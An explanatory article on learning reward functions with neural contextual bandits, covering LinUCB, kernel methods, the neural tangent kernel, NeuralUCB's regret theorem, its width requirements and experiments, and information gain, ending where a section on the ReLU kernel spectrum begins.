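# Learning a reward function from bandit feedback with neural networks: known guarantees on regret and sample complexity

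## The problem: learning a reward function from the actions one tries

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action and sees a noisy reward for only that action. Before each choice, the learner also sees a description of every available action, so it can apply what it learns about one action to similar ones. For example, a news site that can show a visitor any of twenty articles shows one and records whether the visitor clicks, but never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on the other nineteen. A doctor choosing among treatments faces the same problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which represent the actions in the simplest version of the problem, where actions have no descriptions.

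To do well, the learner needs a reward model, a function fitted to the rewards so far that predicts an action's mean reward from its description. Most of the early theory used a linear function. Neural networks can fit far more kinds of reward, and since about 2020 theorists have been working out what they can still prove when a network replaces the linear function. They want to know how much reward the learner loses while it learns, and how many observations it needs before acting on the model is nearly as good as knowing the true mean rewards.

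The answer matters to researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their users intend. Users often understand what they want only implicitly and can't write it down as a formula, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward function from the user and then optimising it. This works only if the learned reward converges to one that is safe to optimise, and does so with a practical amount of data. *STARC*, a paper on measuring how far apart two reward functions are, states that it is typically unknown when a given reward learning algorithm will reach such a reward with high probability.

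Bandit theory answers a narrower question because it assumes that each observed reward equals the true reward plus noise that averages out. If human raters consistently overrate flattering answers, the learner converges to the raters' average score, including that bias, and the theorems still hold. The theory does give an explicit convergence rate in terms of quantities that can be defined in advance.

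### The protocol

The interaction runs for T rounds. In each round:

1. The learner sees K contexts, one for each available action. A context is a vector of d numbers that describes the action and, where it matters, the person or situation the action is for.
2. The learner picks one action. Write xₜ for the context of the action it picks in round t.
3. The learner receives the reward rₜ = h(xₜ) + noise.

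The function h is unknown, fixed, and takes values between 0 and 1. The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before and is sub-Gaussian (its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, as is true of any bounded noise). *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) uses this setup for NeuralUCB, an algorithm that explores using a neural network's gradients. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) instead gives each round a single description and each action a separate label. Combining the description and the label into one vector converts between the two forms.

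In ordinary supervised learning, the learner's choices don't affect its dataset, so fitting the data as well as possible is close to the best strategy. A bandit learner's actions determine which rewards it observes, and the same strategy can fail badly. Foster and Rakhlin show this with an example that has two actions and no contexts. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy learner tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its first trial. Its average then stays at 0 because the learner never tries it again, and the learner loses 1/4 in expected reward in every later round.

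Partial feedback causes this problem. If the learner saw both rewards every round, the second action's average would soon recover, whichever action the learner took. Because the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes, it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action because its reward is uncertain.

### Regret and sample complexity

Write xₜ* for the context of the best action available in round t. The regret over T rounds is the total mean reward that the learner lost against someone who knew h:

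Regret(T) = the sum over t = 1, …, T of h(xₜ*) − h(xₜ)

Regret is computed from each action's expected reward, so luck in the observed rewards does not count. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero. Most upper bounds in this field grow as √T times a measure of how complicated the reward function is.

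Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to find an action or policy within ε of the best, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action from the contexts on offer. A regret bound implies a sample-complexity bound if each round's contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If we pick at random one of the T policies the learner followed, one per round, its expected shortfall on a new round is the average of the T policies' shortfalls, which is the expected regret divided by T. So if regret is at most C√T, the shortfall is at most C/√T, which is at most ε once T reaches C²/ε². A version of this bound that holds with high probability has an extra term of order 1/√T.

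A bound obtained this way can be very pessimistic. In *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation*, Pacchiano, Lee and Brunskill (2024) construct a problem whose actions are the nodes of a binary tree with L levels. A hidden path runs from the root to one leaf. That leaf has mean reward 1, the other nodes on the path have mean reward 1 − 2ε, and all nodes off the path have mean reward 1 − 12ε. A learner that moves down the tree, testing only the nodes next to the path it has found so far, needs about 2L·log(2L/ε)/ε² samples. Converting the regret bounds of two standard general-purpose algorithms gives a sample bound that grows as 2^L. With 20 levels, ignoring logarithms and the common factor 1/ε², the first figure is 40 and the second is about a million. Pacchiano and colleagues suspect that the algorithms do use more samples than necessary on this problem, and that the gap is not only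 due to loose analysis.

The two goals also conflict. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a tighter limit on regret during exploration raises the smallest achievable error in the final recommendation. Roughly, a learner that rarely tries the actions that look worse stays less sure that they are worse. Someone who cares only about the final model may do better by spreading the trials evenly.

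Regret is also an average, which limits the safety guarantees it can provide. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. For example, a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages only 0.01 per round, but the learner may have taken an action worth 0 in 100 of those rounds when one worth 1 was available.

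### What one does with the learned reward

Once the learner has a reward model ĥ, the obvious strategy is to take the action with the highest predicted reward. Regret and sample complexity, defined above, measure how well this strategy performs.

The other use starts from a reference policy π₀, which already chooses actions sensibly, and shifts it towards higher predicted reward. This is the tilted policy:

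π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(ĥ(xₐ)/τ) / Z

Here xₐ is the context of action a, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and τ is a temperature. This policy maximises expected predicted reward minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose π₀ picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and the model predicts a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B. The tilted policy then picks B 23% of the time at τ = 1, 86% of the time at τ = 0.25, and almost always at τ = 0.1.

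Errors in the model have different effects in the two cases. If the policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward, a tiny error can change its choice between two nearly tied actions, but the wrong choice then loses little reward. In a tilted policy, an error of size e multiplies an action's weight by exp(e/τ), so the model has to be more accurate at lower temperatures. The data also have to cover the actions that the tilted policy favours, because the model's predictions are unreliable where data are missing.

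### Linear rewards as the yardstick

Theorists understand the linear case best, and the neural results follow it closely. In this case, h(x) = θ*·x for an unknown vector θ* of length at most S. Most later papers build on the analysis in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári.

The learner starts with regularised least squares. It forms the matrix V = λI + Σ x xᵀ, summing over the contexts of the actions it has taken, and estimates θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ r x. The matrix V records how much the learner has seen in each direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once, the true θ* lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂:

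√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ β, where β = R·√(d·log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S

R is the scale of the noise, L is the maximum length of a context vector, and t is the number of observations so far. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has tried often and wide in the others. Its guarantee is harder to prove than for a fixed dataset, because past noise influences which actions the learner tries next. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues say that several earlier authors overlooked this dependence and published faulty arguments. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' proof uses a tail inequality for martingales, which are sequences whose next step averages zero given the past.

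The ellipsoid implies that, for any context x, the true mean reward lies within β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x) of the prediction θ̂·x. The learner takes the action with the highest plausible reward, which is the prediction plus this margin, or bonus. This rule is called optimism, or UCB (upper confidence bound).

As a small example of the rule, let d = 2, λ = 1 and, for easy arithmetic, β = 1. The learner has played the action (1, 0) 99 times for a total reward of 60, and the action (0, 1) three times for a total of 2. Then V is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and θ̂ = (0.6, 0.5). A third action, (0.6, 0.8), is also available.

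| Action | Times played | Prediction | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |

The learner picks the third action, which it has never tried. Linearity lets it predict that action's reward from the other two. Playing the third action once also lowers the bonus for (0, 1) from 0.50 to 0.46. The β used here is smaller than the one the formula gives, which is about 2.95 for rewards between 0 and 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05. With that larger β, (0, 1) scores slightly higher than the third action.

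The chosen action's score is at least the best action's score, which is at least the best action's true reward. So the regret in a round is at most twice the chosen action's bonus. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the bonuses over T rounds is at most β·√T times the square root of the sum of xₜᵀV⁻¹xₜ. That last sum grows slowly because each choice in an uncertain direction makes that direction less uncertain. For contexts of length at most 1 and λ = 1, Foster and Rakhlin bound it by 2d·log(1 + T/d). With β of order √d, the total regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

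No algorithm can improve on d√T in general, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) list as the optimal rate for linear bandits in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. When the number K of actions per round is modest, a better rate is possible. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved an upper bound of order √(dT) up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound. Their upper bound depends on K only through a logarithm, so the improvement disappears when K is exponential in d.

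By the conversion above, d√T regret corresponds to d²/ε² samples. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that means 40,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. This figure does not depend on the number of possible contexts, and one would like to keep that independence when the reward is no longer linear.

### Kernels and the RKHS norm

Kernels extend the linear analysis to nonlinear rewards. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two contexts as the inner product of their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), which may have infinitely many coordinates. A reward of the form θ·φ(x) is linear in the features but can be highly nonlinear in x. Least squares and the UCB bonus depend on the feature vectors only through their inner products, so the learner can calculate both from the kernel without computing φ. The most important kernel for neural networks is the neural tangent kernel, whose features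 are the parameter gradients of a very wide network.

Two quantities in the regret bound change. The dimension d may now be infinite, so an effective dimension replaces it, counting the feature directions that the observed contexts use appreciably. The bound S on the length of θ* becomes a bound on h's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which is the length of the shortest θ that produces h.

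The norm is small when h gives similar values to contexts that the kernel treats as similar. If **h** is the vector of h's values on some set of contexts, and H is the matrix of kernel values between those contexts, then the norm is at least √(**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**). For two contexts with k(x, x) = 1 and similarity 0.9 to each other, a reward of 1 on both requires a norm of about 1.03. A reward of 1 on one and 0 on the other requires about 2.3, or about 7.1 if the similarity is 0.99. Since S enters the width β of the confidence ellipsoid, a reward that jumps between similar contexts leads to more regret.

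### No guarantee is free of assumptions

Without any conditions on h, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than linearly in T. Suppose each round offers two actions, each with its own context, and no context ever appears twice. Independent fair coin flips set the mean reward of each context to 0 or 1, and rewards have no noise. The better action pays 1 unless both coins came up 0, so it earns 3/4 on average. The rewards the learner has already seen are independent of the two on offer, so it earns 1/2 on average whichever action it picks. Its expected regret over T rounds is therefore T/4, whatever network it uses and however much computation it has. Because T/4 is an average over the coin flips, for each algorithm there is some fixed reward function on which its expected regret is at least T/4.

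Any theorem that guarantees regret growing more slowly than T must therefore exclude this case through some assumption. The most commonly stated assumption is realisability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to the class that the learner fits. Realisability alone does not exclude the coin-flip reward, because a large enough network can represent any pattern of zeros and ones on 2T distinct contexts. The class must also be small. For a finite class F and A actions, the best general rate that Foster and Rakhlin give is √(A·T·log|F|). A class that contains every coin-flip pattern has 2 to the power 2T members, so with two actions the bound is about 1.7T, which is worse than the trivial bound of T.

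One can also run a separate bandit algorithm for each distinct situation, without a function class. With N situations and A actions, the regret is of order √(A·N·T), up to logarithms, which is fine when the same few situations keep recurring but useless if every round brings a new one.

Kernel bounds exclude these coin-flip rewards through the norm, which is large because the flips assign values to 2T contexts without regard to similarity. If the kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, the average of **h**ᵀH⁻¹**h** over the coin flips is at least a quarter of the trace of H⁻¹, and that trace is at least 2T for any kernel. The squared norm is therefore at least T/2 on average.

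Zhou and colleagues write that they assume only that the reward function is bounded. Their regret theorem therefore covers the coin-flip reward, but it doesn't guarantee sublinear regret in that case. The regret bound contains a term proportional to S·√T, where the parameter S must be at least √(2**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**) and H is the neural tangent kernel matrix. For coin-flip rewards, S is of order √T or more, so the bound is of order T or more.

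## NeuralUCB: a trained network with a confidence bonus from its gradients

NeuralUCB adapts the linear method to a neural network. The linear learner predicts θ̂·x and adds a bonus computed from x and the matrix V. NeuralUCB instead predicts with a trained network and computes the bonus from the network's gradient at x. Zhou and colleagues proved that, if the reward's norm is not too large, NeuralUCB's regret is of order d̃√T up to logarithmic factors, where d̃ is an effective dimension. To their knowledge, this was the first near-optimal regret bound for a contextual bandit algorithm based on a neural network. The proof requires a network so wide that training hardly changes its gradients, and the networks in the paper's experiments are far narrower.

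### The algorithm

The network has L layers of weights and m units in each hidden layer:

f(x; θ) = √m · W_L σ( … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) … )

Here σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The vector θ lists all p weights, and θ₀ is its initial value. The gradient g(x; θ) is a vector of p numbers, each giving the rate at which the output changes with one weight.

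The learner draws the initial weights at random, but in pairs, so that the network's output starts at exactly zero. Each context must contain the same numbers twice, a requirement that can be met by replacing x with (x, x)/√2. Each hidden layer has two halves with identical random weights, and each half processes one copy of the context. In the last layer, the weights for the second half are the negatives of those for the first, so the two halves cancel. The gradient is not zero, because the halves no longer cancel if a weight changes in only one of them.

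The learner also starts a p × p matrix Z at λI, which plays the role of V. Each round then has four steps:

1. For each available action, compute the score f(x; θ) + γ·√(g(x; θ)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x; θ)/m).
2. Take the action with the highest score and observe its reward.
3. Add g gᵀ/m to Z, where g is the gradient at the chosen action's context.
4. Reset the weights to θ₀ and run J steps of gradient descent on ½ Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − rᵢ)² + ½mλ‖θ − θ₀‖², summing over all rounds so far.

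The second term in step 4 penalises distance from the initial weights, much as regularisation in the linear case pulls θ̂ towards zero. The multiplier γ corresponds to β. Its main part is R·√(log(det Z/det λI) + 2·log(1/δ)) + √λ·S, where R is the noise scale and S bounds the size of the reward function in a sense defined below. The full formula adds corrections for the network's finite width and for stopping gradient descent early.

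### The neural tangent kernel

As in other kernel methods, only the inner products of the gradients affect the bonus. The neural tangent kernel of a network maps two inputs to the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs. At finite width, this kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a fixed function that stays the same throughout training. This function depends only on the depth, σ and the variance of the initial weights.

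For NeuralUCB with one hidden layer (L = 2), Zhou and colleagues' definition gives a simple formula. If two contexts of length 1 are at an angle φ to each other, then

k(x, x′) = (sin φ + 1.5·(π − φ)·cos φ)/π

This lets us calculate how much playing one context reduces the learner's uncertainty about another. Suppose the learner has played 20 times, always in the same context x, with λ = 1 and a very wide network. The bonus for a context x′, divided by γ, is then √(1.5 − 20·k(x, x′)²/31). Before any plays, it is √1.5 ≈ 1.22 for every context.

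| Angle between x′ and x | k(x, x′) | Bonus for x′, divided by γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| 10° | 1.45 | 0.38 |
| 60° | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.22 |

Playing x twenty times removes most of the uncertainty about the rewards of contexts within 10° of x, but almost none about those at right angles to it.

### Why a very wide network is nearly linear

The first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its initial weights is

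f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The paired initialisation makes the first term zero. The remaining term is linear in θ − θ₀, with g(x; θ₀) as a fixed feature vector, but nonlinear in x. The approximation is good as long as the weights stay close enough to θ₀ that the gradients barely change.

In a wide network, the weights don't have to move far to change the output. The gradient has length of order √m, so a step of length about 1/√m in the right direction changes the output by about 1. The initial weight vector does not get shorter as m grows, so the relative change in the weights goes to zero. The penalty in step 4 gives a bound on the distance moved. At θ₀ the network outputs zero, so with rewards of size at most 1, the training loss after t rounds starts at no more than t/2. The minimiser can't have a higher loss, so its penalty ½mλ‖θ − θ₀‖² is at most t/2, and its distance from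 θ₀ is at most √(t/(mλ)). Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of 2√(t/(mλ)) for the weights that gradient descent reaches.

Even a small movement of the weights changes the gradients, because a ReLU unit's gradient jumps when its input changes sign. Zhou and colleagues use an earlier result that the relative change in the gradient is at most of order ‖θ − θ₀‖^(1/3), times factors in L and log m. Combined with the distance above, this gives bounds on the linearisation errors that shrink only as m^(−1/6), so halving such a bound takes a network 64 times as wide.

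Measured changes can be much smaller than this. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/m as they increased the width m. They also found that linearised networks' predictions agreed closely with those of the original networks at practical sizes. But *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that linearising a finite network can lower its accuracy by 5% even on the easy task of telling aeroplanes from cars. The paper also computes the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. This kernel classified 77% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite network. The linear theory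 therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what these networks learn.

### From linear features to a regret bound

The regret proof treats NeuralUCB as a linear bandit with feature vectors φ(x) = g(x; θ₀)/√m, and keeps track of the resulting errors. It starts by showing that the reward is exactly linear in these features on every context that appears. Let H be the TK × TK matrix of neural tangent kernel values between all the contexts in all T rounds, and let G be the matrix whose columns are their feature vectors. In a wide enough network, GᵀG is close to H. If H is invertible, GᵀG is too, so the columns of G are linearly independent and some θ* satisfies

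h(x) = g(x; θ₀)·(θ* − θ₀) for all TK contexts

This holds for any reward function, because there are at least as many weights as contexts. The vector θ* is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to find it. If **h** is the vector of h's values on the contexts, the solution closest to θ₀ has √m·‖θ* − θ₀‖ = √(**h**ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹**h**), which is at most √(2**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**). The factor of 2 accounts for the difference between GᵀG and H. The norm parameter S can be any number at least as large as this upper bound.

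The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues now applies, with φ(x) in place of x and S as the bound on the length of the unknown vector. The analysis enlarges γ because NeuralUCB builds Z from the current gradients, where the linear analysis would use the initial ones, and because gradient descent only approximates the least-squares solution. The regret in each round is then at most twice the chosen action's bonus, as in the linear case, plus a linearisation error.

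It remains to add up the bonuses. The linear analysis bounded the sum of their squares by 2d·log(1 + T/d). Applied directly, that bound would have the number of weights p in place of d, and it would be useless for a wide network. But the same inequality has a sharper form, 2·log(det Z/det λI). Since det(I + GGᵀ/λ) = det(I + GᵀG/λ), one can replace a p × p determinant by a TK × TK determinant, whose size does not depend on the width. Including the contexts of actions that the learner didn't take only makes it larger. Replacing GᵀG by H then leads to the effective dimension:

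d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ)

An eigenvalue s of H adds log(1 + s/λ) to the numerator, so eigenvalues much smaller than λ add very little. For example, with T = 1,000, K = 4, L = 2 and λ = 1, the eigenvalues add up to 6,000. If 20 of them equal 300 and the rest are negligible, d̃ is about 14.

Some papers define the effective dimension as the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s, which gives 19.9 in this example. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) uses this definition to bound the log-determinant. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) instead adapts Zhou and colleagues' definition to differences between actions, again so that the regret bound does not depend directly on the number of weights.

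### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 4.5 of Zhou and colleagues, has these conditions:

- The reward function h takes values between 0 and 1, and the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R.
- Every context has length 1 and repeats its first half in its second half.
- The smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0.
- The learner's input S is at least √(2**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**), and λ is at least 1 and at least 1/S².
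- The step size of gradient descent is a small constant divided by mTL + mλ.
- The width m is at least some polynomial in T, K, L, 1/λ, 1/λ₀, 1/S and log(1/δ).

Write D = d̃·log(1 + TK/λ). Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ 3√T · √(D + 2) · [R·√(D + 2 + 2·log(1/δ)) + E + 2√λ·S] + 1

The term E = (λ + C·TL)·(1 − λ/(TL))^(J/2)·√(T/λ), where C is a constant, is the error from stopping gradient descent after J steps. It drops below √λ·S once J is of order TL/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. If T = 1,000, L = 2 and λ = S = C = 1, that takes about 44,000 steps per round, and each step uses all the data collected so far.

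With R and λ constant and enough steps, the regret is of order √(d̃T)·max(√d̃, S), up to logarithmic factors. This becomes d̃√T when S is at most about √d̃. If h has a finite RKHS norm ‖h‖ under the neural tangent kernel, √2·‖h‖ is a valid choice of S. Zhou and colleagues state this last bound with ‖h‖, but their own derivation gives ‖h‖².

Suppose the kernel is linear, with d features and feature vectors of length at most 1. Then I + H/λ has at most d eigenvalues different from 1, and none exceeds 1 + TK/λ, so d̃ is at most d. The bound becomes d√T up to logarithms, which matches the result of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for linear rewards. However, the kernel of a ReLU network is not linear, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that NeuralUCB achieves d√T when the true reward is linear.

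Because of its large constants, the theorem is much more informative about how regret grows than about its size in an experiment of ordinary length. In the example with 20 equal eigenvalues, if the reward varies only along those directions and R = 1/2, S = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound at T = 1,000 is about 15,000, although the regret can't exceed 1,000. If the 20 eigenvalues grow in proportion to T, the bound stays above T for more than 600,000 rounds.

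### Where the structure of the reward enters

The theorem covers every bounded reward function, because S is finite whenever the set of contexts is finite and H is invertible. But for the coin-flip rewards of the previous section, S is so large that the bound is useless.

The eigenvalues of H show why such rewards are hard. Let c be the component of **h** along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. That direction adds c²/s to **h**ᵀH⁻¹**h** and log(1 + s/λ) to D, so a small s increases S and a large s increases d̃. The bound is good only if H has few large eigenvalues and the reward has very small components along the other eigenvectors, which is a strong smoothness assumption stated through the size of a parameter.

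*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses this trade-off to prove that the NeuralUCB bound grows at least linearly in T if the reward has a component of constant size along every eigenvector. Coin-flip rewards have this property on average, since the expected squared component along any eigenvector is at least 1/4. Because the result is about the upper bound, NeuralUCB's actual regret could grow more slowly for some of these reward functions, though not for coin flips.

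The quantity behind S also appears in ordinary supervised learning. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts a bound of order L·√(**y**ᵀH⁻¹**y**/N) on a wide network's error on new examples after it learns from N examples with labels **y**. In both settings, a network in this regime learns quickly only if the target is simple as measured by the kernel.

The algorithm also needs S as an input, but the learner can't compute √(2**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**) because it depends on the true reward function and all the contexts, including future ones. If S is too small, the theorem doesn't apply, and if it is too large, the learner explores more than it needs to. The effective dimension also depends on future contexts. For some kernels it grows only logarithmically with T, but for ReLU networks it can grow much faster, as the next section explains.

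### How wide the network has to be

The exact linear representation is the first step that needs a wide network, and Lemma 5.1 of Zhou and colleagues gives the width as

m ≥ C·T⁴K⁴L⁶·log(T²K²L/δ)/λ₀⁴

The powers of T, K and λ₀ come from a result of Arora and colleagues, who proved that a width of order L⁶/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, brings the inner product of two initial gradients within about ε of its infinite-width value. The NeuralUCB proof needs the TK × TK matrix of these inner products to be within λ₀/2 of H. Errors of size ε in every entry can add up to TKε, so the proof takes ε = λ₀/(2TK). Substituting this into 1/ε⁴ gives T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴, up to a constant.

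For T = 1,000, K = 4 and L = 2, the factor T⁴K⁴L⁶ is 10¹² × 256 × 64, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. With that many units in the hidden layer and 20 numbers in each context, the network would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ weights, before counting the constant, the logarithm and λ₀.

The factor 1/λ₀⁴ can also be very large, because λ₀ is no larger than the smallest eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 submatrix of H for any pair of contexts. With one hidden layer, a pair 10° apart forces λ₀ below 0.05, which multiplies the required width by more than 160,000. If the same context appears twice, λ₀ is zero and the theorem as stated does not apply. Listing each distinct context once in the first step would probably fix this, because θ* only has to match the reward at distinct contexts. H is invertible as long as no two contexts are parallel, and bandit papers commonly treat this as a mild assumption. *Quantum-Enhanced Neural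 Contextual Bandit Algorithms* (2026) still calls it mild and standard.

Later steps of the proof require an even wider network. Controlling gradient descent requires a width of at least order T⁷L²¹, which is about 2 × 10²⁷ in the same example. The linearisation error in each round is of order m^(−1/6)·T^(5/3)·L³, and in the theorem these errors can add at most 1 to the total regret. Setting T times the per-round error equal to 1 gives a width of order T¹⁶L¹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁵³, ignoring constants and logarithms.

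These widths are sufficient for the proof, but there is no reason to think they are necessary, and Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote that their bound on the width is likely not tight. A network needs at least 4,000 weights to match arbitrary rewards at 4,000 contexts. If each context contains 20 numbers, a hidden layer of about 190 units gives the network about that many. Nobody has closed the gap between this count and the proof's requirement, though some later work has narrowed it for related algorithms. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) studies a method that learns from comparisons and bases its exploration on the network's last layer. An earlier analysis required a width of order t¹⁴ after t rounds, and this one requires order t⁶, which is still of order 10¹⁸ at t = 1,000.

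### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on three synthetic reward functions and four classification datasets. The synthetic tasks had four actions per round, with contexts drawn at random from the 20-dimensional unit ball. The reward functions for a context x were 10(x·a)², xᵀAᵀAx and cos(3x·a), where a is a random vector and A a random matrix, and each reward had normal noise with variance 1 added. In the classification tasks, the learner had one action per class and lost 1 when it picked the wrong class. The datasets were covertype (54 features, 7 classes), magic (10 features, 2 classes), statlog (8 features, 7 classes) and the MNIST handwritten digits (784 features, 10 classes).

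All the networks had one hidden layer, and the algorithm differed from the one in the theorem in several ways:

| | Theorem | Synthetic tasks | Classification tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Any T | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Width | At least order T⁴K⁴L⁶/λ₀⁴ | 20 | 100 |
| γ | Changes by a formula | Constant, tuned | Constant, tuned |
| Matrix Z | Full | Full | Diagonal only |
| Retraining | Every round, gradient descent on all data | Every 50 rounds, stochastic gradient descent | Every 100 rounds after round 2,000, stochastic gradient descent |

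The diagonal approximation was necessary in practice because the full Z would have about 600 billion entries for the MNIST network, which has about 784,000 weights.

The baselines included LinUCB, which assumes a linear reward, and GLMUCB, which passes a linear function through a fixed nonlinear curve. KernelUCB used a standard Gaussian-shaped kernel. BootstrappedNN trained ten networks on resampled data and picked actions using a randomly chosen one. Neural ε-greedy trained the same kind of network as NeuralUCB, but explored by taking a random action with small probability ε. NeuralUCB₀ kept the initial gradients as fixed features and fitted a linear model to them exactly, so the linear theory applies to it without linearisation error.

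NeuralUCB had much lower regret than LinUCB, which failed on nearly all the tasks. GLMUCB learned only some of them. Neural ε-greedy fell between the linear methods and NeuralUCB, which suggests that the gradient bonus directs exploration better than random choice. BootstrappedNN came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets but needed more computation. KernelUCB did worse than NeuralUCB, but the comparison is not quite fair because KernelUCB stopped adding new data after 1,000 rounds to save time. The researchers tuned every method by grid search and reported the best setting, whereas a learner facing a new problem would have to use rounds for that search.

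These experiments don't test the theorem closely. The proof's first step is to represent the reward exactly on every context using the network's gradient features, but the synthetic networks had only 420 weights for 40,000 contexts, far too few to do this for an arbitrary reward. Two of the three synthetic rewards can also exceed 1, the theorem's limit, although rescaling would fix that.

In the regime that the theorem covers, NeuralUCB and NeuralUCB₀ behave almost identically, and Zhou and colleagues say that their regret bounds are comparable. In the experiments, however, NeuralUCB did better. The advantage seems to come from features that change during training, rather than from the different ways the two algorithms set γ, because Neural ε-greedy also beat a version of itself with fixed initial gradients, and neither of those uses γ. The proof treats changes in the features as an error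 and assumes a network wide enough to keep them small, so it can't explain why they help.

NeuralUCB's good results also depended on the order of the data. Zhou and colleagues shuffled each classification dataset at random. Deb and colleagues later ran NeuralUCB, again with 100 hidden units and a diagonal Z, on six datasets in a harder order. Every 500 rounds, they raised the share of examples from the class on which the algorithm had been least accurate. Across 20 runs, the results of NeuralUCB and the other neural baselines varied widely, while two new algorithms by Deb and colleagues were more consistent.

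## How fast the complexity term grows, and what that does to the regret bound

The NeuralUCB bound is of order d̃√T, so it guarantees sublinear regret only if the effective dimension d̃ grows more slowly than √T. For a ReLU network, d̃ can grow almost as fast as T. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) bounds this growth and proves that a different exploration scheme still has sublinear regret. But in ten dimensions, halving the paper's bound on average regret takes about a million times as many rounds.

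### Information gain

Papers on kernel bandits usually measure complexity by information gain. Suppose that h is a random draw from a Gaussian process with kernel k, which means that its values at any set of contexts are jointly normal and that h(x) and h(x′) have covariance k(x, x′). If the learner plays contexts x₁, …, x_T and the noise is normal with variance σ², the rewards contain

½ log det(I + K_T/σ²)

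nats of information about h, where K_T is the matrix of kernel values between the contexts played. The information gain γ_T is the largest value of this expression over all sequences of T contexts. It therefore doesn't depend on which contexts the learner happens to meet.

For example, when k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 1, one reward gives ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. A hundred rewards in the same context give ½ log 101 ≈ 2.3 nats, because each repetition adds less than the one before. A hundred rewards in contexts with zero similarity to each other give about 35 nats.

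If vₜ is the variance of h(xₜ) given the earlier rewards, the information equals the sum of ½ log(1 + vₜ/σ²) over the rounds. Up to a constant factor, √vₜ is the exploration bonus before it is multiplied by β, so an upper bound on γ_T also limits the sum of the squared bonuses.

NeuralUCB defines the effective dimension d̃ so that d̃·log(1 + TK/λ) equals log det(I + H/λ). This is twice the information gained from observing one reward for each of the TK contexts, with noise variance λ, so it is at most 2γ_TK, where γ_TK is the maximum information gain from TK rewards. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, recall that the other common definition of effective dimension, the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s, also agrees with information gain up to logarithmic factors.

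### The spectrum of the ReLU kernel

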